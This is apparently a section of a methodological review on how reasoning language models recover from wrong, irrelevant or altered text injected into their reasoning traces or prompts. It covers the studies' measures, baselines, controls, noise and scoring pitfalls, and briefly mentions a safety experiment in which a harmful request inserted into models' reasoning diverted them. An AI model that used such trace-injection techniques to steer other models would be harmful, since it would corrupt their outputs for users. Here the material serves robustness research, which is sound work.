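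An answer in the trace can also prompt more checking. Vitenko trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B to describe the original model's internal state in words, and read its descriptions at the ends of paragraphs. When the next paragraph began with "Wait" or another sign of doubt, 58% to 62% of the descriptions mentioned an answer, compared with 22.5% when an ordinary paragraph followed. So models commonly start rechecking after reaching an answer, as well as commonly stopping there. Whether a model rechecks or stops after an injected answer probably depends on the wording, and a boxed result under a "Final Answer" heading favors stopping.

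### Correct steps with an altered result

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested how a stated result influences a model. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and changed a few digits of the results at the ends of its calculations, leaving the earlier steps intact. In one multiplication, 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, they changed a single digit of the product, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. A model that relied on the steps could still get the right answer by redoing the last addition.

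They put the altered reasoning in the user's message rather than in the trace, after the question and the words "Below is your previous thought." They tested DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, Doubao, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. They scored each model only on problems it could solve without the altered text. The problems were long additions and multiplications, with one to six altered digits, and six word problems, with one altered digit each.

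Cui and colleagues call their measure the compromising rate:

r = D / (2D − C)

D is the number of digits the researchers altered, and C is the number of those digits that reappear in the model's answer. If the model repeats none of them, r is 0.5, and if it repeats them all, r is 1. With two altered digits and one repeated, r is 2/3. A calculation with more wrong digits than the researchers planted scores 2. Because the scale starts at 0.5, an average of 0.67 on the word problems means a model adopted the false digit about a third of the time, rather than two thirds.

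The table shows the average rates on the word problems. Besides the plain version, Cui and colleagues tried a hint that the reasoning might contain errors, a statement that it did contain errors and should be ignored, and the same statement with a supplied opening for the model's output.

| Model | No warning | Hint of errors | Told to ignore it | Told to ignore it, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
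| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

Without a warning, three of the five models adopted the altered result every time, and two of those three still did so when told to ignore the reasoning. There were so few problems that one or two answers can change a rate substantially, so o3-mini's worse results with a warning may be due to chance. On the additions and multiplications, all five models were susceptible without a warning, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most susceptible. Models generally noticed the alteration more often when more digits were changed.

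Some models adopted the altered result despite doing the work correctly. In the duck-egg word problem with millions of eggs, the correct income is $42,223,104. Kimi k1.5 correctly calculated the two parts of the last multiplication as 42,000,000 and 223,104, but then gave their sum as 42,225,104, the altered figure.

Thinking time sometimes fell by more than 60%, although Cui and colleagues argue that a careful model should need more time than usual for this task, since it has to solve the problem, inspect the earlier reasoning and compare the results. They attribute the drop to the models' confidence in the supplied result, which led to only a brief check. With the altered text, DeepSeek-R1 spent less time on the word problems, while o3-mini, which resisted better, spent more. In the addition problems, deleting the passages that recheck the earlier reasoning made models more resistant to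 the altered digits, perhaps because those passages had made the false result look verified.

The altered text sometimes ended DeepSeek-R1's thinking without a final answer. This happened on three of the six word problems. The scoring excludes such runs, so DeepSeek-R1's rates in the table are based on the other three problems.

All of this evidence comes from early 2025 models and concerns text in the user's message. It suggests that a confident conclusion inside the reasoning trace could plausibly also make a model stop checking early, but an injection test would have to confirm that.

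### What a study has to state

A report of an injection test should state whether an end-of-thought marker follows the injected text. If one does, the length of the responses and how often they contain a second marker would help readers judge whether the model stopped thinking. Without a marker, readers would benefit from knowing how often the model ended its thinking immediately after the injected text.

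The report should also state how the text ends and quote any cue that follows it. A truncated trace, like the shortest irrelevant texts of Yang and colleagues, can stop mid-sentence, which gives the model something to continue. A complete trace usually ends with an answer. A cue such as "Wait", or the "But wait" that Yang and colleagues tried in a separate experiment, matters because a model that corrects itself after the cue might not have done so without it.

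Studies also differ in how they treat reasoning in the response. Yang and colleagues score only the final answer, so they count such reasoning as recovery. Phan and colleagues score the thinking and the response separately, so readers can decide whether to count it.

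## The comparison run and the measures of recovery

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly after an injection may be robust or fragile, depending on its accuracy in a clean run, with nothing injected. Researchers combine the two results in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Gap, relative drop and recovery rate

Let C be the accuracy in the clean run and I the accuracy with injection, on the same questions. Two measures follow directly:

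recovery gap = C − I

relative drop = (C − I) / C

Yang and colleagues measure recovery by the gap but report their worst result as a relative drop of 92%. The same 20-point gap is a relative drop of 22% for a model that starts at 90% and 67% for one that starts at 30%.

The recovery rate leaves out the questions that the model failed in the clean run:

recovery rate = questions solved in both runs / questions solved in the clean run

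Li and Goyal use this kind of measure. If the injection never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the recovery rate would be 1 minus the relative drop. But models sample their answers, so some answers change from wrong to right by chance, which raises I without affecting the recovery rate.

A researcher can also sample several continuations after the same injection. If K of N continuations are correct, the question can simply contribute K/N to the accuracy or the recovery rate. Von Recum and colleagues instead sampled eight continuations and applied three thresholds:

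at least one: K ≥ 1

majority: K ≥ ⌊N/2⌋ + 1

all: K = N

With eight continuations a majority means five, so an even split counts as a failure.

The following invented example has five questions, one clean run per question and four continuations after injection, so a majority means three.

| Question | Model A, clean run | Model A, correct after injection | Model B, clean run | Model B, correct after injection |
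|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 4 of 4 | right | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | right | 4 of 4 | right | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | right | 4 of 4 | right | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | right | 0 of 4 | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | right | 0 of 4 | wrong | 0 of 4 |

Model A scores 100% in the clean run and 60% with injection (12 of 20 continuations). Model B scores 60% and 40%. The recovery rate and the three thresholds in the next table use only the questions that each model solved in the clean run.

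| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery gap | 40 points | 20 points | B |
| Relative drop | 40% | 33% | B |
| Recovery rate | 60% | 50% | A |
| At least one correct | 60% | 100% | B |
| Majority correct | 60% | 33% | A |
| All correct | 60% | 0% | A |

On each question, Model A either always recovers or never does, so the threshold makes no difference to its score. Model B recovers some of the time on every question it can solve, so it scores perfectly under the loosest threshold and very poorly under the strictest. B has a smaller relative drop than A despite its worse recovery rate because of question 4, which B failed in the clean run and then got right twice after the injection. Model A still gives more correct answers after the injection, and its gap is larger because it had more correct answers in the clean run.

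The thresholds also distort the size of an effect. If each of N continuations is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N and the chance that all are correct is p^N. With eight continuations, a model with p = 0.75 on every question would score almost 100% on "at least one", 89% on "majority" and 10% on "all". With four continuations, it would score 32% on "all", so studies with different N are not comparable on that measure.

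Von Recum and colleagues focus on the majority threshold because an occasional unlucky sample affects it less, but it understates moderate damage. When p falls from 1 to 0.75, the majority measure falls by only 11 points. The "at least one" measure is lenient and can also be unsteady. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B on problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem each time. Average accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer ranged from 33.3% to 50.0%.

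### The selection effect

Studies often keep only the questions that a model solved in a clean run. When answers are sampled, the model solves some of those questions by luck, so its clean accuracy on them is really below 100%, and the injection doesn't cause every later error.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 50 half the time. In a clean run, it solves about 75 questions, the 50 certain ones and 25 of the others. If it then answers those 75 again with nothing injected, it solves the 50 certain ones and about 12.5 of the remaining 25. That is 62.5 out of 75, so its accuracy on these questions appears to drop 17 points, from 100% to 83%.

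In general, let p_i be the probability that the model solves question i. The question passes the filter with probability p_i, and it both passes the filter and survives a second independent run with probability p_i². The expected score of the second run on the kept questions is therefore

Σ p_i² / Σ p_i = E[p²] / E[p]

This equals 1 only if the model either always solves or never solves each question. A majority threshold doesn't remove the problem. In the example, if the model produced eight fresh clean samples for each kept question, it would get a majority right on about 79% of the questions.

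A stricter filter, which keeps only questions that the model solved in all k clean runs, helps. The expected score of one further run is then E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k], or about 0.998 for the example with k = 8. How well the filter works depends on the questions, as three invented mixtures show.

| Mixture of questions | Next clean run after 1 of 1 correct | Next clean run after 8 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
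| half at p = 1, half at p = 0.5 | 83.3% | 99.8% |
| half at p = 1, half at p = 0.9 | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 66.7% | 90.0% |

Requiring a correct answer in all eight clean runs filters out almost all questions that the model solves only half the time, but a question it solves 90% of the time still has a 43% chance of passing. Small drops in accuracy can therefore be artefacts even after a strict filter.

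The effect is larger when a model must answer a question correctly in every one of several rounds. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presents each question eight times and defines retention as the fraction of initially correct questions that the model has answered correctly in every presentation so far. A model with sampled answers would have a retention of 67% after eight presentations on the first mixture in the table, even if the way the questions were presented had no effect on its answers.

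Von Recum and colleagues kept 600 mathematics problems that all their models had solved, and wrote that, as a result, "observed errors arise only from interventions". That doesn't follow, as the derivation shows. In Li and Goyal's data, the clean solve rate made a large difference to recovery. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model recovered 16.1% of the time on questions it had solved in one of eight clean runs, and 58.9% of the time on questions it had solved in all eight. For Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 40.9% and 91.3%. Li and Goyal point out that a model that has overcome a distraction still has to solve the problem.

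The 40.9% rate is far above the one in eight that Qwen3-1.7B achieved in clean runs. This is probably because most of these tests inserted the text partway through a trace that had led to the right answer, so the model kept some of its own successful work. The retained work makes the injected run look better than it should, while selection makes it look worse. The original clean accuracy can't correct for both effects.

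The first remedy is to run the model again without injection after choosing the questions, and use that result as the baseline. If the model in the 100-question example scored 70% with injection, the drop would be 13 points from the fresh baseline of 83%, rather than 30 points from the supposed 100%. When the text goes in partway through a trace, the fresh run should start from the same partial trace.

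### Keeping only questions that every model solves

When models are tested on different questions, a difference in recovery may come from the questions rather than the models. Testing only on questions that every model solves avoids this problem. Li and Goyal, for example, report one set of results on questions that all 15 of their models solved eight times out of eight, and another on questions chosen separately for each model.

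The weakest model limits how hard the shared set can be. For a strong model, the questions may be so easy that it can start again and finish in a few lines, which is weak evidence that it would recover during a long derivation. Adding another weak model would also remove questions and could change every other model's score. The models still differ in ability and training, a limit that *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* acknowledges for its own shared set. A question that a small model solves eight times out of eight may still be near the limit of its ability, while being well within a large model's.

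Separate sets avoid the easy questions but bring back the selection effect, and its strength differs between models. The most informative design would probably report results on both kinds of set, with a fresh baseline for each, and also show recovery by clean solve rate, as Li and Goyal do.

### Control injections

A fresh clean run corrects for luck, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the misleading content. The injected text also interrupts the trace, makes it longer and usually comes from another author. A control injection keeps some of these features but leaves out the misleading content. If the model does as badly with the control as with the misleading text, the misleading content is not needed to explain the drop in performance.

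| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut the trace and resume it unchanged | luck on the selected questions, or damage from stopping and restarting |
| Inject neutral text of equal length | interruption or added length |
| Inject correct reasoning by another author | unfamiliar style or an outside author |

The simplest control is to cut the model's trace at the insertion point and sample new continuations with nothing added. Both the selection effect and the benefit of the retained work affect the results, so this control is the right baseline for text inserted at that point. When the insertion point is the start of the trace, the control is the same as a fresh clean run.

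None of the seven interventions by von Recum and colleagues resumes the model's reasoning unchanged. The closest inserts a correct next step written by another model. On the mathematics problems, with the insertion point at 10% of the trace, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 0.851 with the correct step and 0.816 with a wrong one. These scores are about 15 and 18 points short of perfect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored lower with the correct step (0.919) than with the wrong one (0.938). Most of the shortfall in these cases evidently has little to do with the error. Without an unchanged resumption, it is unclear how much of it is luck and how much is a reaction to another model's writing.

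The same control matters for claims about timing. When a correct step is inserted, the small R1-Distill model's score rises from 0.851 at 10% of the trace to 0.962 at 90%. A later cut leaves more of a successful solution in place, so scores should improve somewhat with later insertion regardless of what text is injected.

Neutral text is harder to design, since text can be disruptive without being misleading. QwQ-32B scored 0.994 after a wrong step at the 10% point but 0.847 after an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, so using the paragraph as the baseline would make the wrong step appear beneficial. Bland sentences in the style of a trace would be a closer match, as long as they don't restate the question or otherwise help the model. The control should also include any phrase that joins the injected text to the trace, such as the "Wait. Let me think" that Li and Goyal put before their distracting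 text.

To test whether any outside text lowers scores, Li and Goyal started the traces with correct partial reasoning from stronger models, on problems that the tested models could already solve in eight out of eight attempts. All 15 models scored between 98.1% and 99.7%. Outside text at the start of a trace is therefore not harmful in general, which makes the much lower scores with distracting text more convincing evidence that the distraction itself is harmful.

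This control also has a weakness, because correct reasoning may already contain the answer. In a related test on problems that the models could rarely solve, Li and Goyal found the correct answer in 18.6% of the injected partial traces. In their programming experiments, they checked for this by ending the thinking immediately after the injected text. With the longer texts, most models did at least as well as when they could continue thinking, so their success didn't require further reasoning.

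*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a control of this kind with agents. The agents resumed from the early steps of successful attempts, and steps from failed attempts served as the negative control. If both had helped equally, the benefit could not have come from the quality of the reasoning. Each trial used a different trace, so that no single unusual trace could determine the result.

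A study that finds no effect also needs to check that its test could have detected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in how models tend to behave, compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. The method it adapts also includes changes with a known effect and sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no effect. An injection study could likewise compare two sets of clean runs and include one text that reliably lowers accuracy.

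### Samples, pairs and seeds

Even with the right baseline, the measured gap varies from one experiment to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this variation. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise because a different set of questions would have been easier or harder. The variances add up:

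total variance = data variance + prediction variance

More samples per question reduce the prediction noise. Comparing the two runs question by question reduces the data noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Suppose that question i has the fraction c_i of its fresh clean runs correct and the fraction r_i of its injected runs correct. Then, for n questions,

d_i = c_i − r_i

gap = mean of d_i

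standard error = standard deviation of d_i / √n

An approximate 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Wang illustrates the benefit of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half. Without pairing and with one answer per problem, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies to one model with and without injection.

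*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that treating a model's eight answers to one question as independent makes the standard error too small. In an extreme case, a model solves half of 200 questions every time and the other half never. Counting its 1,600 answers separately gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the correct figure for the 200 questions is 3.5. Researchers who use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should therefore resample whole questions with all their answers.

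A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices in a run. Results from a single seed are especially unreliable on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The variation was among the largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of that size. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two groups of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

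Yang and colleagues used one seed for all their experiments, but they also bootstrapped their results. A bootstrap interval computed by resampling questions reflects noise from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, even with one answer per question. Their averages over many questions are therefore more reliable than one might expect from a single seed, but their results on the 30 AIME questions alone are much less reliable.

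Claims about training also need repeated training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained a model on Greek reasoning, changing only the training seed, and its accuracy moved by up to 7.7 points. A researcher who trains only one model with each method could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method on recovery.

### Greedy decoding

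Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reduces randomness but also discards information about how often a model recovers. Suppose that after an injected error a model gives "So" a probability of 51% and "Wait" 49%, and that it recovers only after "Wait". Under greedy decoding the model would never recover, though in ordinary use it would recover almost half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, just to reduce variance.

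Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate the selection effect either. Repeating a clean run may reproduce the same answer and give a perfect score. But even a harmless insertion changes the input, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The model may then reason differently and fail a question it had solved by luck.

Even with greedy decoding, a model's output isn't always repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes greedy runs with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, it hardly varied. A reasoning model's two most probable next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding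 difference can change which one it picks. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), outputs repeated exactly within one number format but diverged between BF16 and another 16-bit format. These results would both hold if output repeats on a fixed setup but can change with the hardware or number format. Clean and injected runs should therefore at least use the same machines and settings.

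### Scoring faults

Recovery often takes extra tokens, and a model that reaches its output limit before answering is usually marked wrong, so its score reflects the limit as well as its ability to recover. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy and that outputs close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Even without any intervention, 13% of the AIME 2025 runs in *DoubtLess* (2026) reached a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens, though at most 4% did on the other benchmarks. An injection that doubled the length of the reasoning would push more runs over the limit.

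The token limit can also bias comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues allowed R1-Distill models 32,668 generated tokens but two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, only 16,384. Comparing sizes within a family is safer than comparing families. A simple precaution is to report, separately from accuracy, the share of runs that hit the limit without a final answer, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos do.

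Scoring can also go wrong when the program reads the injected text. If an injected wrong solution ends with a boxed 1/9 and the program takes the first boxed answer in the whole output, it records 1/9 even if the model later corrects it. A program that takes the last boxed answer makes the same mistake when the model corrects itself but doesn't box the new answer. When the injected reasoning is correct, the model can get credit for an answer it never gave. Removing the injected text before scoring prevents both errors.

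Extraction can also go wrong without any injection. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that after their training on Greek reasoning, about a quarter of the answers were not in the requested format, so their scoring program had to search the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues checked 270 scored outputs by hand and found that 268 were scored correctly. Li and Goyal used a program to check mathematics, then had a language model review the answers that the program had marked wrong. This review recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but its mistakes can only raise the score. Injected runs usually have more wrong answers to review, and therefore more chances for such mistakes, so the measured gap between injected and uninjected runs may be slightly too small.

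Lucky guesses also hide failures to recover. If a model recovers with probability r on a question with four options and otherwise guesses at random, its expected score s is

s = r + (1 − r)/4

If a model that fails to recover guesses at random among four options, a score of 40% corresponds to a true recovery rate of only 20%. This correction is rough, because a misled model may choose the option in the injected text instead of guessing at random. Guessing can also raise scores on numerical questions. Von Recum and colleagues found that the 20 most common answers covered 52.78% of their mathematics problems, and they kept at most 20 problems with any one answer.

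### Length overhead

Two models can recover equally often at very different cost. Length overhead measures the extra reasoning:

length overhead = (length with injection − clean length) / clean length

Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each trace after injection, excluding the injected text, with that of the model's original trace. After an injected Wikipedia paragraph, Llama-Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, scored between 0.968 and 0.975 on mathematics, depending on the insertion point. This was only about two percentage points lower than after a correct step. But its reasoning grew by 158% on average with the paragraph, compared with 9% with the correct step. Measuring only accuracy would miss that a user would have paid for more than twice as many tokens.

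Overhead needs the same controls as accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 390% more after a wrong step and 404% more after a correct one, so the error can't explain the increase. Selection may explain part of such increases. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more often correct, so a filter for correct answers tends to keep traces that happened to be short. A second run would probably be longer on average even with nothing injected.

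Average percentage changes can also mislead. If one trace grows from 500 to 5,000 tokens and another shrinks from 5,000 to 500, the changes are +900% and −90%. Their average is +405%, although the total length hasn't changed. Reporting the median or total token count alongside the average would reveal this. The count should include the response, since some models continue reasoning there.

Shorter reasoning is not necessarily better. In the experiments of von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing shortened the reasoning of most models but also lowered accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos account for both length and accuracy by dividing the total number of words by the number of correct answers. This measure can favour a model that stops early on hard questions without solving them, so it supplements accuracy rather than replacing it.

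## Recognising an unhelpful thought and recovering from it

A model that answers wrongly after an injection may be unable to tell that the text is unhelpful, or it may recognise this when asked but still continue from the text when it appears in its own reasoning. Yang and colleagues (June 2025, published at EMNLP that November) tested recognition and recovery separately, using the same questions and unhelpful texts, and found a large gap between the two.

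### Judging the text when asked

In the recognition test, Yang and colleagues put a question and a piece of unhelpful text in the user's message and asked the model to judge the text with a yes or no. For uninformative text, they asked whether it contained the detailed information needed to solve the question or was just rambling. For irrelevant and misdirecting text, they asked whether it had solved the given question or a different one, and for incorrect text, whether it had solved the question correctly. The right answer was always "no".

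In early trials, the models tended to solve the question themselves despite instructions not to. The researchers therefore started every trace with the words "Okay, so I need to figure out whether the thinking process provided". This means the recognition test also injects text into the models' reasoning, though the text is helpful.

The five R1-Distill models, with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, recognised uninformative text best, followed by irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect text. Accuracy generally rose with size, and the large models were nearly perfect on irrelevant text. All five did poorly on incorrect text, worse than they did at solving the same questions from scratch. The instructions ruled out the most reliable method, which is to solve the question and compare the answers, and this may partly explain the low scores. The 7-billion-parameter model often solved the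 question anyway instead of judging the text, which accounted for 62% of its errors on incorrect text and 89% on full irrelevant traces.

Since "no" was always right, these scores show only how often a model rejects bad text. A fuller measure would also count good text:

balanced accuracy = (share of unhelpful texts rejected + share of helpful texts accepted) / 2

A model that always answered "no" would score 100% in the recognition test but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Yang and colleagues checked for the opposite bias by showing the models correct traces with the instruction used for incorrect text. The models accepted these far more reliably than they rejected the incorrect ones, so they apparently lean towards approving any reasoning that addresses the question.

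The check did not cover the instruction for irrelevant text, where the large models were nearly perfect. The shortened traces are also a problem, because the first tenth of a trace normally doesn't reach a solution, so "no" is a natural answer even when the fragment concerns the right question. Showing the models the first tenth of a correct trace would test whether they were noticing the change of subject. Large models can surely distinguish unrelated subjects, such as photosynthesis and polynomials, but their near-perfect scores on short fragments are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

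### The same text inside the trace

For the recovery test, the researchers placed the unhelpful text at the start of the trace and let the model continue reasoning from there. Of the 2,064 questions, 1,172 were multiple-choice science questions from ARC Challenge. The rest came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and AIME 2024.

Without injected text, all five R1-Distill models averaged above 70% accuracy, and the larger ones did better. Every kind of unhelpful text lowered their accuracy. Irrelevant text, incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text lowered it the most, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

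Recovery takes more than recognition, because the model must also go on to solve the question. A simple formula helps to judge whether that extra work could explain such a loss. Let R be the chance that the model abandons the text, C its accuracy in the clean run, and W its accuracy when it follows the text. If a model that abandons the text then does as well as in the clean run, its accuracy with injection is

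I = R · C + (1 − R) · W

If following the text never leads to the right answer, W is 0 and R = I/C. A loss of 92% then means that the model abandoned the text only 8% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It would be higher if starting again were difficult, but only extreme difficulty would account for a loss of this size in a model that normally solves most of the questions.

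### When the smallest model did best

When the first tenth of an irrelevant trace was injected, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The raw scores understate the difference in robustness, because the largest model was more accurate without the injected text. For example, if accuracy without injection were 72% for the smallest model and 84% for the largest (invented figures), the smallest would have kept about 1.5 times as large a share of its accuracy (1.3 × 84/72).

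Yang and colleagues call this a non-scaling or inverse-scaling trend, because performance usually improves with model size. They found it across datasets and in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The trend was weaker when they injected a third or two thirds of the irrelevant trace, and scores hardly varied with model size when they injected all of it. The finding therefore applies to short irrelevant text at the start of the trace, not to recovery in general. Von Recum and colleagues, who intervened partway through a model's own reasoning, found that larger models were usually more robust.

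The R1-Distill models differ in base model as well as size. DeepSeek-AI built the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions on Qwen models and the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions on Llama models, so comparing the smallest with the largest also compares Qwen with Llama. s1.1 and EXAONE Deep show the same trend, which makes it less likely that the base model fully explains it.

The same trend appeared in a safety experiment, where the smallest model in each family was the least likely to be diverted by a harmful request inserted into its reasoning.

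### Cues to think again

A model might recover if something reminded it to check its reasoning. Yang and colleagues tried two reminders. One was an instruction in the user's message that warned that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes and asked the model to look for them. The other was the sentence "But wait, let me think again" at the end of the injected text.

| Reminder | Kind of injected text | Change in accuracy |
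|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's message | all kinds | −0.05 to +0.02 |
| "But wait, let me think again." | incorrect, or full-length misdirecting | +0.15 to +0.34 |
| "But wait, let me think again." | all other kinds | +0.02 to +0.13 |

The instruction had almost no effect. The added sentence helped, but with incorrect text or full-length misdirecting text, the models still reached at most about half of their accuracy without injected text. Larger models still did worse than smaller ones when the injected text was short and irrelevant.

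The sentence may work partly by reopening reasoning that seemed finished. That can't be the whole explanation, because full irrelevant traces also end with an answer and gained much less from the sentence. A more likely reason is that an incorrect trace contains an error that rechecking can find. An irrelevant trace may be sound reasoning about another question, so checking its steps finds nothing wrong.

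In a related experiment, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut off a model's reasoning and added a cue before letting it continue. Within the assistant's turn, cues such as "Wait" or "Hmm" produced about the same success rate as unrelated words such as "turtle", and all stayed close to the rate with nothing added. Success rose substantially when the cue came as a new message from the user, possibly because a few words after a long stretch of reasoning look like more of the same reasoning, while a new turn marks a break. Yang and colleagues also put their instruction in the user's message, but before the unhelpful text. An outside reminder may need to come after the mistake to have much effect.

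### Sixty traces read by hand

To see how a model recovers or fails, Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures from the 70-billion-parameter model with short irrelevant text injected into its reasoning.

| Outcome | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the model noticed in its trace that it was on the wrong question | 16 |
| Success | the model returned to the right question only in its response | 9 |
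| Success | the model got the right answer by chance | 5 |
| Failure | the model carried on in the manner of the irrelevant text | 28 |
| Failure | the model returned to the right question but made a mistake | 2 |

In one success the model wrote, "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." Nine of the other successes would have counted as failures if only the thinking had been scored.

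In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its reasoning, but it checked only the steps of the problem it was wrongly working on. After the opening about photosynthesis, for instance, it might ask, "Wait, do plants make sugar or starch first?" Answering that would not help the model with the polynomial. Counting words such as "wait" would therefore make these failures look like careful self-correction.

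The sample is small and comes from one model and one kind of text. The researchers read equal numbers of successes and failures, so the table doesn't show how often each outcome occurs overall. It also doesn't show why smaller models recovered more often, because nobody read their traces in the same way.

### From the gap to a claim about self-monitoring

Other researchers had described the self-checks of reasoning models as "meta-cognitive", meaning that the models monitor their own thinking. Yang and colleagues conclude that this ability falls far short of general self-monitoring. Their argument has roughly these steps:

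1. Large models can tell that irrelevant text is unhelpful.
2. This judgement, together with the ability to solve the question, should be enough for recovery.
3. The same models often fail to recover when the same text stands in their own trace.
4. When they fail, they still check their work, but only within the wrong problem.
5. Reminders to think again do not restore their accuracy.

Large measured effects support the third and fifth steps, and a consistent pattern in a small sample supports the fourth. The first step is plausible despite the missing control. The second is the most doubtful, because the recognition and recovery tests differ in much more than the position of the text.

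| | Recognition test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the unhelpful text | user's message | the model's own trace |
| Task | judge the text | solve the question |
| Hint about what is wrong | the instruction names the possible fault | none |
| Start of the trace | a sentence about judging the text | the unhelpful text |
| Output | yes or no | a full answer |

In the recognition test, the model is asked whether the text solves a different problem, and its thinking is started on that question. In the recovery test, the model has to raise the question itself. It could fail to recover just because it never considers the question, even if it would judge the text correctly when asked.

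Yang and colleagues could reply that self-monitoring means raising the question unprompted. Their conclusion would then hold, since a model that checks its own thinking only when told what to look for isn't monitoring it in any general sense. But on that reading, the experiments don't show that models lose the ability to recognise unhelpful text once it is in their own trace. To test that, a researcher could inject irrelevant text followed by "Have I been solving the given question or a different one?" If accuracy returned to normal, the models' failure would lie in not asking the question, rather than in being unable to recognise the text. The sentence that Yang and colleagues added, "But wait, let me think again", doesn't identify the fault, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

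Another objection, from von Recum and colleagues, is that this set-up is less realistic and closer to an attack through the prompt, because the injected text comes first and the trace contains nothing that the tested model wrote for the question. The model has no restatement of the question or partial solution of its own to return to, so the result may be weak evidence about how a model behaves when it goes astray halfway through a good solution.

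### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a comparison that removes most of these differences. The model sees the same question and the same wrong reasoning or answer, either in the user's message or at the start of its own turn, and in both cases has to reach the right answer. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

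A blind spot of 0 means where the error appears makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never corrects an error in its own turn. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. These models could often correct an error in the user's message but failed to correct the same error in their own turn.

Tsui also tested two of the R1-Distill models that Yang and colleagues had used. SCLI5 contains trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, GSM8K-SC contains grade-school problems with an error planted by GPT-4.1, and PRM800K-SC contains mathematics problems with errors that language models actually made.

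| Model | Questions | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | SCLI5 | 90.6% | 46.2% | 0.49 |
| R1-Distill 8B | GSM8K-SC | 69.2% | 59.9% | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill 8B | PRM800K-SC | 49.1% | 48.9% | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill 70B | SCLI5 | 95.8% | 85.0% | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill 70B | GSM8K-SC | 88.9% | 91.6% | −0.03 |
| R1-Distill 70B | PRM800K-SC | 62.5% | 65.6% | −0.05 |

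The place of the error mattered little, except for the smaller model on trivial questions. This suggests that much of the gap found by Yang and colleagues could come from the other differences between their two tests. But the comparison isn't decisive. All the errors Tsui tested concern the right question, so the results don't cover irrelevant text, where the gap between recognition and recovery was widest. Tsui also limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and defined the second condition by the assistant's turn rather than by the thinking markers.

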